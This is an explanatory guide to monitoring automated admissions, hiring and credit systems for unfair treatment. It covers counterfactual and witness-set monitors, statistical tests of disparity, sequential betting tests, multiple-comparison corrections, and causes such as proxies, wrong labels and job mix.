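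The jump may also be unrelated to a protected characteristic. Alexa's alert did not mention race, and Unica had to find that connection herself.

Some counterparts are implausible. A search that changes each input separately might invent a 22-year-old with 20 years of work experience, whose strange score shows little about how the system treats real people. Biewer and colleagues accept such false alarms because the alternative is to compare applicants only with each other. The monitor could then detect unfair treatment of Alexa only if someone with her grades and a degree from the neighbouring university applied in the same year. They expect a competent reviewer to recognise an implausible counterpart in most cases. That seems reasonable for three alerts, but checking three hundred would be much harder. Before looking for a cause, the reviewer should ask whether the counterpart could exist.

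A positive score does not prove fairness, because the search may run out of time before it finds a bad case. Even a perfect score can mean very little, because the search begins with the applicant's own data. The output distance there is zero, so under a contract like the one above the normalised score starts at 1. If the search finds no case with a lower F, the reviewer sees a 1, which means "as fair as possible". Baum and colleagues warn that the monitor's design should not suggest that a failed search proves the system fair to that person.

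The monitor also can't detect unfairness that comes from treating different people alike. Suppose two applicants have identical CVs, each with a two-year gap, but one was being treated for cancer and the other was on a long holiday. If the form has no field for the reason, their inputs are identical and they get the same score. No fairness contract would flag this, although the first applicant may have good grounds to complain.

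#### Who decides what counts as similar

All of this depends on the distances, and nobody has a general method for choosing them. Dwork and colleagues suggested that a system might learn them from data. Biewer and colleagues give no defaults for fairness monitoring, because the systems it could cover are too diverse. The people who set up a monitor therefore have to choose the distances and f for each use.

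Their choices can decide whether an alert occurs. If the university treats neighbouring places in the ranking as nearly equal, Alexa's gap of 15 points breaches the contract. If it treats one place as a major difference, the same gap may be within the limit, and she is rejected without an alert. An organisation could reduce its alerts this way without changing any scores.

Technical choices can have similar effects by accident. In the hiring example, input distance is the square root of the average squared difference between two applicants' marks. Suppose the employer adds 15 marks that the scoring system ignores and on which the first two applicants are identical. Their input distance falls from 0.0045 to 0.0022, and the permitted difference from 0.037 to 0.019. Their harmless gap of 0.03 now triggers an alert, although their scores and everything that produced them are unchanged.

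Reviewers should also be careful about who sees the counterparts. An applicant who learned which small change would raise their score could make that change on the next application, even if it was untrue. Baum and colleagues suggest that limiting access might be reasonable for this reason, although they generally favour more transparency.

### Comparing applicants with real people

*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) takes the approach that Biewer and colleagues rejected. Its monitor, Clemont, stores every past decision. For each new decision, it searches for earlier people whose inputs were within a set distance of the new person's but who received a clearly different output. It gives the reviewer all of them, a group the paper calls a witness set.

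Everyone in a witness set is a real applicant, so the reviewer doesn't have to ask whether such a person could exist. The reviewer may also be able to read the earlier applicant's file and see why a human decided as they did. But the monitor has few applicants to compare at the start, and it can miss unfairness until someone comparable applies. It also has to keep data on every applicant, whereas a group monitor can keep a few totals and discard the individual decisions.

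The alert also doesn't show which of the two outcomes is wrong. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to a woman today, and Clemont finds a similar man whose loan the bank approved in March. The bank may have been unfair to her or too generous to him. He already has the money, so a correction will probably affect only her.

Gupta and colleagues tested Clemont on three standard datasets, using models that other researchers had built. The share of decisions with a violation depended heavily on the model. For ordinary models, it was 0% or 2.9% on German credit data, 0.1% or 23.2% on American income data, and 1.8% or 55.4% on COMPAS. Models trained to be fair generally had fewer violations. At 55.4%, Unica would have about 2,270 files to check instead of three, and the alerts would no longer help her choose which to read. A rate that high suggests that the model or the definition of "similar" needs attention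 before anyone reviews single cases.

### Changing only the protected characteristic

In *Unbiasing on the Fly*, Mamman, Basri and colleagues (2024) propose a simpler method that avoids the question of distance. A monitor copies an applicant's data and changes only the protected characteristics, such as sex or race. If the system's decision differs for any copy, the monitor sends the case to a reviewer, who sees the original, the copies and an explanation of how the system reached its results. The reviewer can accept the decision or override it.

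Each applicant has one copy for every combination other than their own. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, so each applicant has 39 copies. Covering every combination can reveal unfairness that affects only a particular one, such as older women from one ethnic group.

These alerts are easier to interpret than Alexa's. If the system rejects a woman but would accept a man with an identical file, the reviewer doesn't need to decide whether the two are similar. The alert also directly concerns a protected characteristic.

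However, the method misses proxies. None of the admissions system's inputs is a protected characteristic, so the monitor would have nothing to change and would raise no alert about Alexa.

The same problem can arise when the system does receive the characteristic. Mamman and colleagues mention Amazon's CV-screening tool, which marked down CVs containing words like "women's", according to a 2018 Reuters report. Suppose a CV lists a women's chess club and the monitor changes the applicant's recorded sex to male. The CV still mentions the club and is still marked down for it, so both versions receive the same low score and the monitor raises no alert.

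#### Adding known proxies

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) extends the method to proxies listed in advance. Barach's tool sets the protected characteristics and the listed proxies to the values of the favoured group, has the system score the applicant again, and flags the case if the decision changes. He tested it on two models he had trained himself. One used the American income data, with a high income standing in for being advanced, and the other used COMPAS.

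In the income test, one rejected applicant scored 28.1 and would have scored 66.3 after the change. The tool attributes 9.8 points of the difference to sex, 7.2 to age and 4.5 to race. These add up to only 21.5 of the 38.2 points, because the breakdown comes from a simplified linear model of the system. A reviewer can rely on the two scores more than on the breakdown.

Barach also compared ways of choosing which cases to review. About 0.9% of the decisions, roughly 130 of 14,653, were rejections that the change would have reversed. Reviewing the 5% of cases whose scores changed most found 55% of these rejections, while selecting people by group membership found 6%. But the tool already identifies every such rejection when it tests whether the decision changes, so a reviewer could find them all by reading only those files, 0.9% of the total.

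An earlier version of the tool ranked cases by the share of the explanation that came from protected inputs. It did worse than chance at finding the decisions that had changed, because it ignored how close each person was to the threshold. An applicant far below the threshold can lose points unfairly but would have been rejected anyway. Eugene's case is the reverse, since he gained points he didn't need.

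These tests show whether the tool finds decisions that depend on the listed inputs, but not whether it finds discrimination in general, because Barach counts a decision as biased only if changing those inputs changes the result. He describes the tool's output as a signal of possible bias rather than a final judgment.

Correcting every decision flagged by an individual alert can still leave a disparity between groups. Barach reversed all the flagged decisions and recalculated the impact ratios. In the income test, the ratio rose from 0.078 to 0.449 for women and from 0.386 to 0.582 for non-white people. In the COMPAS test, it rose from 0.645 to 0.703 for Black defendants. All three ratios were still below the usual limit of 0.80. In the income data, much of the remaining gap came from education and working hours, which Barach had classified as merit but which are also related to sex and race.

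An employer could therefore resolve every individual alert and still have a group alert. The tool can't determine whether working hours are a fair measure of merit or a proxy for sex, because that depends on the job.

Barach's method and the search for a counterpart miss different things. His method could catch a gradual slope in the scores as well as a jump, but only if someone had listed the ranking as a proxy. The search found the ranking even though no one had suspected it.

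### Evidence from use

In 2023, Biewer and colleagues described their fairness monitor as a toy example, not ready for real-life use. They were working on an implementation and planned a study in which people would make hiring decisions with and without the monitor. Neither appears to have been published by December 2026. Baumeister and colleagues have since built FairMon, but it monitors rates for groups and doesn't search for counterparts. Mamman and colleagues had not built their monitor when they described it.

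Biewer and colleagues partly tested the search on a different problem. They used it to look for driving patterns that would make two Audi diesel cars emit too much nitrogen oxide, based on a model of each car's emissions. For the older car, it found a pattern that exceeded the limit they had set, but it found none for the newer car in 100 runs. They left testing these patterns on the real cars for later. The search can evidently find violations in a model, but a car's speed and emissions are much easier to measure than the similarity of two people.

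The closest evidence about reviewers comes from parole decisions. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), participants decided cases alone, with help from an AI system, and with that help plus a visual explanation that drew attention to the system's bias. The explanations made the decisions fairer, as the title states. This supports showing reviewers evidence of unfairness while they decide, though an invented applicant may be harder to interpret than a direct warning about bias.

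Biewer and colleagues also suggest keeping a log of the fairness scores and checking whether people from some groups receive negative scores more often than others. Only the person who analyses the log would need data on group membership, and the scoring system and the reviewer could work without it. The log could reveal a pattern that no single alert shows, but it would need to contain many more than three alerts.

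## Checking whether the disparity could be chance

The alert in the running example reports an impact ratio of 0.73, based on 240 of 800 applicants advancing in group A and 44 of 200 in group B. Even if the scoring system always gives the same score to the same file, chance affects the ratio through who happens to apply. In another month, a different 200 people from group B would have applied, some stronger and some weaker, and their advancement rate would have differed a little even if the system favoured neither group.

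The gap among these 1,000 people is known and needs no test. Without making assumptions, though, the reviewer can't tell whether it would persist with other applicants. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), an overview of fairness monitoring, similarly explains that without assumptions about how the environment changes, a monitor can easily track fairness over a finite run of decisions, but not over an infinite one.

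### A test and an interval

The two tests that analysts most often use for selection rates are the z-test and Fisher's exact test, according to DCI Consulting Group (2010). The z-test takes four steps and a calculator:

1. Combine the groups. The system advanced 284 of 1,000 applicants, or 28.4%. If the true rates were equal, this would be the best estimate of both.
2. Work out how far the gap typically strays from zero by chance. This is the standard error: √(0.284 × 0.716 × (1/800 + 1/200)) = 0.0357, or about 3.6 points.
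3. Divide the observed gap by the standard error: z = 0.08 / 0.0357 = 2.24.
4. Look up z in a table or spreadsheet to get the p-value, which is about 0.025.

The p-value means that if both groups had the same true rate, about 25 months in 1,000 would produce a gap at least this large in either direction. By convention, analysts call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05, which corresponds to a z of about 2. Fisher's test counts the ways 284 advancements could be distributed among the 1,000 applicants. It gives a p-value of about 0.03 here and is safer for small groups, where the z-test is only a rough approximation.

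The p-value is not the probability that the true rates are equal, so a p-value of 0.025 does not mean that the disparity is 97.5% certain to be real. This misreading is common, and the error is often large. The p-value also does not measure the size of the gap or show what caused it.

An interval is more useful for judging size. This time the reviewer doesn't assume equal rates, so the standard error changes slightly:

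√(0.30 × 0.70/800 + 0.22 × 0.78/200) = 0.0335

95% interval = 0.08 ± 1.96 × 0.0335 = 0.014 to 0.146

The true gap could plausibly be from about 1 to 15 points. More exactly, if the employer computed such an interval every month, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. Few people would act on a 1-point gap, but a 15-point gap would mean the system advances group B at roughly half the rate of group A.

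The same calculation for the impact ratio gives an interval of about 0.55 to 0.97. The interval excludes 1, which would mean equal rates, but includes 0.80, the monitor's limit. The reviewer therefore has fair evidence of some gap but only weak evidence that the true ratio breaches the limit, even though a breach triggered the alert.

These calculations assume that each applicant's outcome is independent of the others. Suppose 40 of the 200 people in group B came through one training course and sent in near-identical CVs. The system would tend to advance or reject them together, so group B would provide less information than 200 independent applicants, and the p-value would be too small. A quick check of where the applicants came from is worthwhile.

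### Why the four-fifths rule is not a test of chance

The monitor's limit comes from the four-fifths rule, which compares two observed rates without accounting for the number of people in each group. Suppose both groups have a true rate of 30%, and group A is so large that its observed rate is also 30%. The monitor then raises an alert whenever group B's observed rate falls below 24%. In a group of 20, that means four or fewer people advance, which happens by chance about 24% of the time. In a group of 200, it means 47 or fewer advance, which happens by chance about 3% of the time.

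| Size of group B | Chance of an alert if B's true rate is 30% | Chance of an alert if B's true rate is 22% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24% | 54% |
| 50 | 14% | 58% |
| 100 | 8% | 65% |
| 200 | 3% | 73% |

With 20 people, an alert is only about twice as likely when there is a real gap as when there is none, but with 200 it is more than twenty times as likely. The same ratio of 0.73 can be almost worthless or fairly strong evidence of a real gap, depending on how many people it is based on.

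The US regulation that contains the four-fifths rule also sets out exceptions to it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a ratio below four-fifths may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the pool of minority or female candidates atypical. A smaller difference may still count if it is both statistically and practically significant. Software that applies the 0.80 threshold without these exceptions uses a cruder test than the regulation does.

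The rule's legal standing is also in doubt. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the guidelines containing the rule are unconstitutional, because they allow liability for unequal effects alone and push employers towards decisions based on race. The federal personnel office then removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), in the National Law Review, reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law on job discrimination, plans to rescind its interpretive guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. The statute has not changed, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still sue over disparate impact. For an employer in the EU, 0.80 was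 always just a convention borrowed from the US, so these changes needn't alter the monitor, but a reviewer shouldn't treat the figure as a legal boundary.

### Real disparities in small groups

A significance test protects against overreading small numbers, but it can also miss real disparities in small groups. Suppose eight people from a minority group apply and the system rejects them all, while it advances 30% of everyone else. If the group's true rate of advancing were also 30%, all eight would be rejected 0.7⁸ = 5.8% of the time. So even rejecting every applicant in the group isn't significant at the 5% level. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) computes, for each group size and overall rejection rate, the lowest share of rejections that would count as significant evidence against the system. Having that number before looking at a small group's result could help a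 reviewer.

When a group of 20 is compared with the 800 people in group A, the z-test is significant only if the system advances at most one person from the smaller group. If that group's true rate is 22%, this happens about 5% of the time. If its true rate is 15%, half of A's, it happens about 18% of the time, so the test would miss the disparity in more than four months out of five.

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real effect. Even the full month of data in the running example gives the test modest power. If the true rates are exactly 30% and 22%, the test reaches significance about 60% of the time.

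Low power also distorts the gaps that reach statistical significance. With 800 and 200 applicants, the observed gap must be at least about 7 points to be significant. If the true gap is 5 points, the observed gap will therefore be too large in every month when group B does significantly worse.

A non-significant result is therefore poor evidence of fairness. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) discusses this in connection with New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. A test can reject the hypothesis that a system is fair, but it can't produce a significant confirmation of it, so asking for more data until an audit is "significant" may make no sense for a fair system. A reviewer who wants positive evidence should fix a tolerance in advance, say 5 points, and check whether the whole interval lies inside it, as an interval from −2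 to 3 points would. The running example's interval runs from 1 to 15 points, so the disparity could be within that tolerance or well above it.

Very large groups create the opposite problem. With 80,000 and 20,000 applicants, rates of 30% and 29% give a p-value of about 0.006, although the impact ratio is 0.97. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) reports the ratio because even minor differences become significant with thousands of cases. At that scale the reviewer can mostly skip the test and look at the size of the gap.

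### Many comparisons at once

Most monitors compare more than two groups. An employer that monitors ten groups at four hiring stages might run 40 comparisons a month. If no real disparity exists and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the employer should expect two false alarms a month. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%, if the comparisons are independent. Before interpreting a p-value, the reviewer needs to know how many other comparisons the monitor made, including the ones that produced no alert.

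The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 40 comparisons, a p-value must be below 0.05/40 = 0.00125 to count as significant, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm to at most 5%. The running example's p-value of 0.025 is 20 times that threshold, so it would not be significant.

If group B's true rate is 22%, the correction lowers the chance of detecting the gap in one month from about 60% to about 15%. An employer that monitors more groups becomes worse at detecting a problem in any one of them, even though monitoring more groups seems responsible.

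A less strict method, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the comparisons it flags. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/40, the second with 0.05 × 2/40, and so on. The method flags every comparison up to the last one that meets its limit. Suppose the three smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0021 and 0.0030, and all the others miss their limits. The first three limits are 0.00125, 0.0025 and 0.00375, so this method flags all three, while Bonferroni's flags only the first.

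The choice between Bonferroni's correction and the milder method depends on what happens after an alert. If an alert leads to an afternoon's investigation, an employer can tolerate some false alarms and should prefer the milder method. Bonferroni's correction suits an alert that automatically suspends the system.

### Looking at the same stream repeatedly

Repeated testing over time also multiplies comparisons. Testing a fair system separately each month at the 5% level produces at least one false alarm in 46% of years. Testing all the data accumulated so far instead doesn't solve this. Ten evenly spaced tests raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 19%, and someone who keeps testing forever will eventually get a significant result from a perfectly fair system. An ordinary p-value is valid only if the analyst fixed the time of the test in advance, so it isn't valid for a monitor that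 recalculates after every decision and stops at the first breach.

In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) tested credit, census and health insurance data for unfairness after every batch of decisions. When they kept the significance level unchanged, the false-alarm rate reached around one half in some settings. They then tried a correction that halves the level each time, starting at 2.5% for the first batch and 1.25% for the second. It kept false alarms down when the data were stable, but it was slow to detect real unfairness because the threshold becomes so strict. By the fifth batch, a p-value has to be below 0.0016.

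#### Testing by betting

Their alternative is a test that stays valid however often anyone checks the results. It works like a series of bets by a sceptic who starts with 1 euro and bets that the system favours group A. Each round compares one applicant from each group, and she stakes a fifth of her current money. She gains that amount if the system advances only the applicant from A, loses it if the system advances only the applicant from B, and neither gains nor loses if both get the same result.

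When the true rates are equal, the two mixed results are equally likely, so no betting strategy makes money on average. The chance that the bettor ever turns 1 euro into 20 is at most 1 in 20, because a higher chance would let her average more than the 1 euro she started with. The monitor raises an alert when she reaches 20 euros, so its false-alarm rate is at most 5% over the whole life of the stream, even if nobody plans in advance when to check the results.

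In symbols, with Y as 1 for an advanced applicant and 0 for a rejected one:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (Y for A − Y for B))

Here λ is the stake, 0.2 in the example. The sceptic may change it, and may even bet on the other group, but she must choose before she sees the result. Chugg and colleagues use a rule that sets the stake using the results of earlier rounds.

With true rates of 30% and 22%, betting a fifth of her money each round is close to ideal for the sceptic. She wins 23.4% of rounds and loses 15.4%. After 200 rounds, one month's worth of group B, she would typically have about 5 euros, and she would need roughly 360 rounds to reach 20. Comparing each applicant from B with the average of four from A uses every applicant and reduces this to about 230 rounds, still more than a month. The ordinary test gave a p-value of 0.025 after one month. The bet takes longer because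 it allows the results to be checked at any time, and the extra wait seems modest for a monitor that runs continuously.

Smaller gaps take much more data to detect. Chugg and colleagues show that the expected time to an alert is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the square of the gap, so half the gap takes at least four times as long. Their method can also test whether the gap exceeds a tolerance instead of zero, in which case the wait depends on the gap minus the tolerance. With a true gap of 8 points and a tolerance of 5, the difference is 3 points, and the wait is about seven times as long as it would be with no tolerance.

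In their experiments, the betting test stayed within its false-alarm limit and, for a given false-alarm rate, almost always found the unfairness soonest. They also swapped a fair model for an unfair one after 400 steps, as an employer might do unknowingly with a software update. The betting test still stayed within its limit, but the test with the halving levels sometimes exceeded its limit because it assumes that the data don't change in character over time.

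#### What later work adds

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) extends the betting test to many groups by using a Bonferroni correction, which raises the threshold for flagging each group. With 40 groups and a 5% level, each sceptic must reach 800 euros instead of 20 to trigger a flag. The chance that the monitor ever wrongly flags any group is then at most 5%. When applied to reports of harm from vaccines, every version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first.

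Some monitors plot an error band. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) distinguish bands that hold at all times together from weaker ones that hold at each single time. A reviewer who receives an alert because the band crossed a limit at an unplanned moment needs the first kind, and the supplier should be able to say which kind the monitor uses.

A monitor with a guaranteed limit on false alarms may still detect nothing. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026), which is not about fairness, proves that every betting monitor keeps its false-alarm limit, but notes that this includes one that never bets and so never raises an alarm. For the class of models it studies, the paper also shows that any valid monitor has a betting counterpart that raises its first alarm no later. Using a betting monitor therefore need not delay detection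 for those models, but a poor choice of bets can still delay it by months. Before treating the absence of an alarm as good news, the reviewer should ask how large a gap the monitor could have detected by now.

### How many alerts are real

Even a well-run test doesn't establish how likely it is that an alert reflects a real disparity, which is what the reviewer needs to know. That likelihood depends on how common real disparities are among the comparisons the monitor makes. Suppose the monitor makes 40 comparisons, 2 of which involve a real disparity, using a test with 60% power and a 5% false-alarm rate.

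| | Comparisons | Share that trigger an alert | Expected alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real disparity | 2 | 60% | 1.2 |
| No disparity | 38 | 5% | 1.9 |
| Total | 40 | | 3.1 |

Of the 3.1 alerts, 1.2, or 39%, are real. If 10 of the 40 comparisons involved a real disparity, the same monitor with the same test would produce 6 real alerts and 1.5 false ones, so 80% would be real.

With Bonferroni's correction and the 15% power computed earlier, the first monitor would average 0.3 real alerts and about 0.05 false ones. About 86% of its alerts would be real, but it would miss 85% of the real disparities each month.

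In *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, Colquhoun (2014) argued that scientists who treat p = 0.05 as a discovery will be wrong at least 30% of the time, and most of the time if their experiments have low power. In *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values* (2017), he calculated that a result of exactly 0.05 favours a real effect by odds of only about 3 to 1. For the monitor above, such a result would raise the odds from 2 to 38 before the test to 3 to 19 after it. An alert that only just reaches significance would then be real about one time in seven, much less often than the average alert.

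In *A counterview of 'An investigation of the false discovery rate'*, Loiselle and Ramchandra (2015) objected that Colquhoun's illustration assumed a real effect in only 10% of experiments, which they found wholly unrealistic. The objection also applies to fairness monitors, since nobody knows the true base rate there either. One could even argue that it is close to 100%, because gaps of exactly zero must be rare, and the Office of Legal Counsel remarks that nearly every job qualification or hiring process affects some protected group more than another. A "real" gap therefore has to mean one large enough to matter. An employer can then estimate the base rate by checking in its own records how many past alerts persisted in later months.

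Reviewers still need this estimate after correcting for multiple comparisons. As Colquhoun (2015) noted in *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)*, such corrections leave the p-value of a single test unchanged, so they don't account for how plausible the effect was beforehand. A reviewer who knows that the supplier retrained the system last week, or that an earlier version had trouble with the same group, has good reason to give an alert more weight than the monitor's average alert.

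### When the data can't decide

Often the reviewer cannot tell whether the gap is due to chance. They can then pool data from several periods, wait for a sample of a stated size, or test the system directly.

#### Pooling periods

*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) quotes a US regulation that allows the first option. When numbers are too small to be reliable, evidence from a longer period or from use of the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere may be considered. If the running example's rates held for three months, the z-value would rise to 3.9 and the interval for the gap would narrow to a range from 4 to 12 points. The interval for the impact ratio would still include 0.80, and it would take about eleven months of data to place the true ratio clearly below the limit.

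The reviewer should not pool data from before and after a change in the system, and should watch for changes in the mix of applicants. Suppose the system advances 40% of each group in March and 20% of each in April. Group A has 400 applicants in March and 100 in April, while group B has 50 and 150. The pooled rates are 36% for group A and 25% for group B, an impact ratio of 0.69, even though the two groups had the same rate within each month. The reviewer can avoid this error by comparing the groups within each month before combining the comparisons.

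Data from the month that triggered the alert also need careful interpretation, because the monitor selected that month for its large gap. A separate test on the next month's applicants avoids this problem. In the monitor with 40 comparisons, about 88% of the alerts that are significant again in the second test reflect real disparities. But so do about one in five of those that are not, so a nonsignificant second result is a reason to keep monitoring.

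#### Waiting for a stated sample

If the reviewer waits for more data, she should choose an end date and write it down before looking at any more results. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 8 points, the employer needs about 300 applicants from group B and 1,200 from group A, or six weeks' worth. Detecting a 4-point gap with the same chance would require about 1,250 applicants from group B, or just over six months' worth. With a betting test, she doesn't have to fix a date in advance, but it will usually take longer to get a result.

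If the gap is real, about 16 fewer people from group B advance each month of waiting than would at group A's rate. The p-value does not measure this harm. Waiting six weeks may be tolerable, but six months is much harder to defend, especially if the reviewer could protect those applicants in the meantime by having someone read their files.

#### Testing the system directly

The third option is to submit pairs of applications that differ in a single input, much as in Barach's audits, so the result doesn't depend on who happens to apply. If the system is deterministic, a single changed decision proves that the input matters for that file. If its scores vary from run to run, the tester needs many pairs. Suppose the two applications get different decisions in 20 pairs, and 18 of those pairs favour group A. Tossing a fair coin 20 times gives a split at least that lopsided about 4 times in 10,000.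 The test can use invented files, so it needs no data on any real applicant's ethnic origin.

Matched pairs can show that the system responds to a particular input, but not that this input explains the 8-point disparity.

A tester can also run a pool of realistic applications through the system and compare the groups' rates. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) describes such an audit for outsiders who can only submit inputs and observe outputs. The audit draws applications from a fixed pool in random order and stops once the evidence for either compliance or a violation is strong enough. When the auditor could see scores as well as decisions, comparing selection rates sometimes took fewer applications, but this helped little when the disparity was close to the tolerance. Comparing error rates took more applications, partly because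 only suitable applicants count. The stopping limits are working thresholds with no exact guarantee.

Systems with a gap near the tolerance often remained undecided within a realistic budget. The running example could easily turn out the same way, because the interval for its impact ratio straddles 0.80. If so, the reviewer should record the result as undecided, along with the interval and the size of gap the test could have detected, so that nobody later takes it as a finding that the system is fair.

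## Deciding whether a real disparity is discrimination

A disparity that is more than chance can still have an acceptable cause. The figures in the running example would look the same if an upload form garbled some applicants' data, if the scoring system were biased, or if the two groups had simply applied for different jobs. The reviewer can separate these causes by working through five questions:

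1. Are the input data wrong for this group?
2. Did the system learn to predict the wrong thing?
3. Does an input act as a proxy for group membership?
4. Do the groups differ in a factor that matters for the decision?
5. Is the use of that factor justified?

Finding one cause doesn't rule out the others. The order puts faults the employer can simply correct ahead of questions that need a legal judgement.

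### Errors in the input data

The reviewer starts by comparing what applicants submitted with what the system received. Suppose the software that reads CVs doesn't recognise some foreign diplomas, and records "no degree" for 30 of the 200 people in group B but 8 of the 800 in group A. Checking 30 rejected files from each group would probably be enough to reveal this. If the reviewer isn't allowed to know who belongs to which group, someone with access to those data has to draw the sample for her.

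She can then have the system score the corrected files. If the impact ratio rises from 0.73 to nearly 1, the diplomas explain most of the gap. If it rises only to 0.78, they explain little of it, and she has to look for other causes.

### The wrong target

A system can receive perfect data and still predict the wrong thing, because developers train it on a label, a recorded outcome that stands for what they want to know. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case, an American algorithm that hospitals used to find patients with complex needs for a programme of extra nursing and appointments. Its developers used the cost of a patient's future care as the label.

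Cost understates Black patients' need for care, even though sick people generally cost more. American hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so it would have passed a calibration check against cost. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with patients' health instead. At the score where the hospital enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Removing this disparity would have raised the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

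The researchers then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label. They compared the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
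| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was the best at predicting its own label, and all three predicted the other outcomes reasonably well. A developer could have defended any of them, yet the Black share of the top group nearly doubled from the first model to the last. When the manufacturer tried a label that combined health and cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score fell by 84%.

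Human discretion helped much less. Doctors could decide whether to enrol patients with somewhat lower scores, and Obermeyer and colleagues found that 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been picked at random, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health had been picked. The doctors saw one patient at a time, and nobody had told them that the score measured cost rather than need.

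Ordinary quality checks can miss this fault. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that cost would have passed a conventional validity test as a reliable, well-measured label. A reviewer therefore needs to put into words what the label is and ask whether the decision is about that. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes much the same question for hospitals.

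Hiring systems often have a similar weakness. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how the supplier pymetrics built its models. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and planning. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database. The label therefore reflected whether someone played like current staff more than whether they would do the job well. If an employer had mostly hired from group A, such a model could favour A's style of play even if it had no bearing on the job. It is unknown whether this happened at pymetrics, because the researchers had no independent measure of job performance.

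### Inputs that act as proxies

Most useful inputs carry some information about group membership, so correlation alone doesn't make an input improper. The reviewer needs to know how strongly the input is related to the group, and how much it improves predictions of the outcome among people of the same group.

Suppose the employer's system awards points for living within 5 km of the office, which 60% of group A and 20% of group B do. If, within each group, people who live nearby stay longer in the job, the employer may be able to justify using this input. If they don't, the input adds to the disparity without helping to predict who will stay.

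Reviewers can also give every applicant the same value for distance and run the system again. In the original run, 44 people from group B advanced, 16 fewer than would have advanced at group A's rate. If 55 people from B advance in the new run and A's rate stays the same, distance accounts for about 11 of those 16. The result is only a guide, because other inputs, such as a postcode or the name of a school, may carry the same information.

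Excluding obvious proxies gives limited protection. Many of pymetrics' models produced racial disparities even though its games contained no names, addresses or hobbies and the company tried to remove bias from every model before using it.

### Different jobs, same total

The employer in the running example was hiring for clerical and technical jobs. Group A's 240 advances consist of 210 from 600 clerical applicants and 30 from 200 technical applicants. The alert doesn't show how group B's applicants were divided between the jobs. Here are two possibilities that fit it equally well:

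| | Group A | Group B, version 1 | Group B, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical | 210 of 600 (35%) | 26 of 80 (32.5%) | 39 of 150 (26%) |
| Technical | 30 of 200 (15%) | 18 of 120 (15%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Total | 240 of 800 (30%) | 44 of 200 (22%) | 44 of 200 (22%) |
| Advances for B at A's rate in each job | | 28 + 18 = 46 | 52.5 + 7.5 = 60 |
| Missing advances due to job mix | | 14 | 0 |
| Missing advances that remain | | 2 | 16 |

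Comparing groups within each level of a factor, as here, is called stratification. The reviewer multiplies the number of group B applicants for each job by group A's rate for that job and adds up the results. In version 1, this gives 46 expected advances. Most of group B applied for jobs where few people advance, so job mix explains 14 of the 16 missing advances. The remaining 2 could easily be chance.

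In version 2, group B applied for the two jobs in the same proportions as group A, so job mix can't explain the disparity. Group B does worse in both. A test that combines the within-job comparisons gives a p-value of about 0.02, compared with about 0.7 in version 1. The reviewer still doesn't know the cause, but she can rule out job mix, an innocent explanation that someone at the employer will almost certainly suggest.

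In a well-known example, the graduate school at the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44% of the men who applied in 1973 and 35% of the women. When Peter Bickel and colleagues compared men and women within departments, most of the gap disappeared, because women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

### When an explanation hides discrimination

Stratification shows how a disparity arises arithmetically, but the disparity may still be unfair because the factor used to stratify may itself be a result of discrimination.

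Suppose that in version 1 group B's applicants had originally chosen jobs in the same proportions as group A, with 150 clerical and 50 technical. A recruiter, or an automatic suggestion on the application form, then steered 70 of them from clerical to technical posts. At group A's rates, each move lowered a person's chance of advancing by 20 percentage points, from 35% to 15%. The 70 moves would therefore mean 14 fewer people advancing, exactly the number that job mix "explained". A reviewer who controlled for job family would remove this discrimination from the figures and conclude that the system was nearly fair, when that was true only of the scoring and not of the hiring process.

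In their study of Berkeley admissions, Bickel and colleagues cleared most departments of bias, but argued that schooling and upbringing had pushed women towards the more crowded fields.

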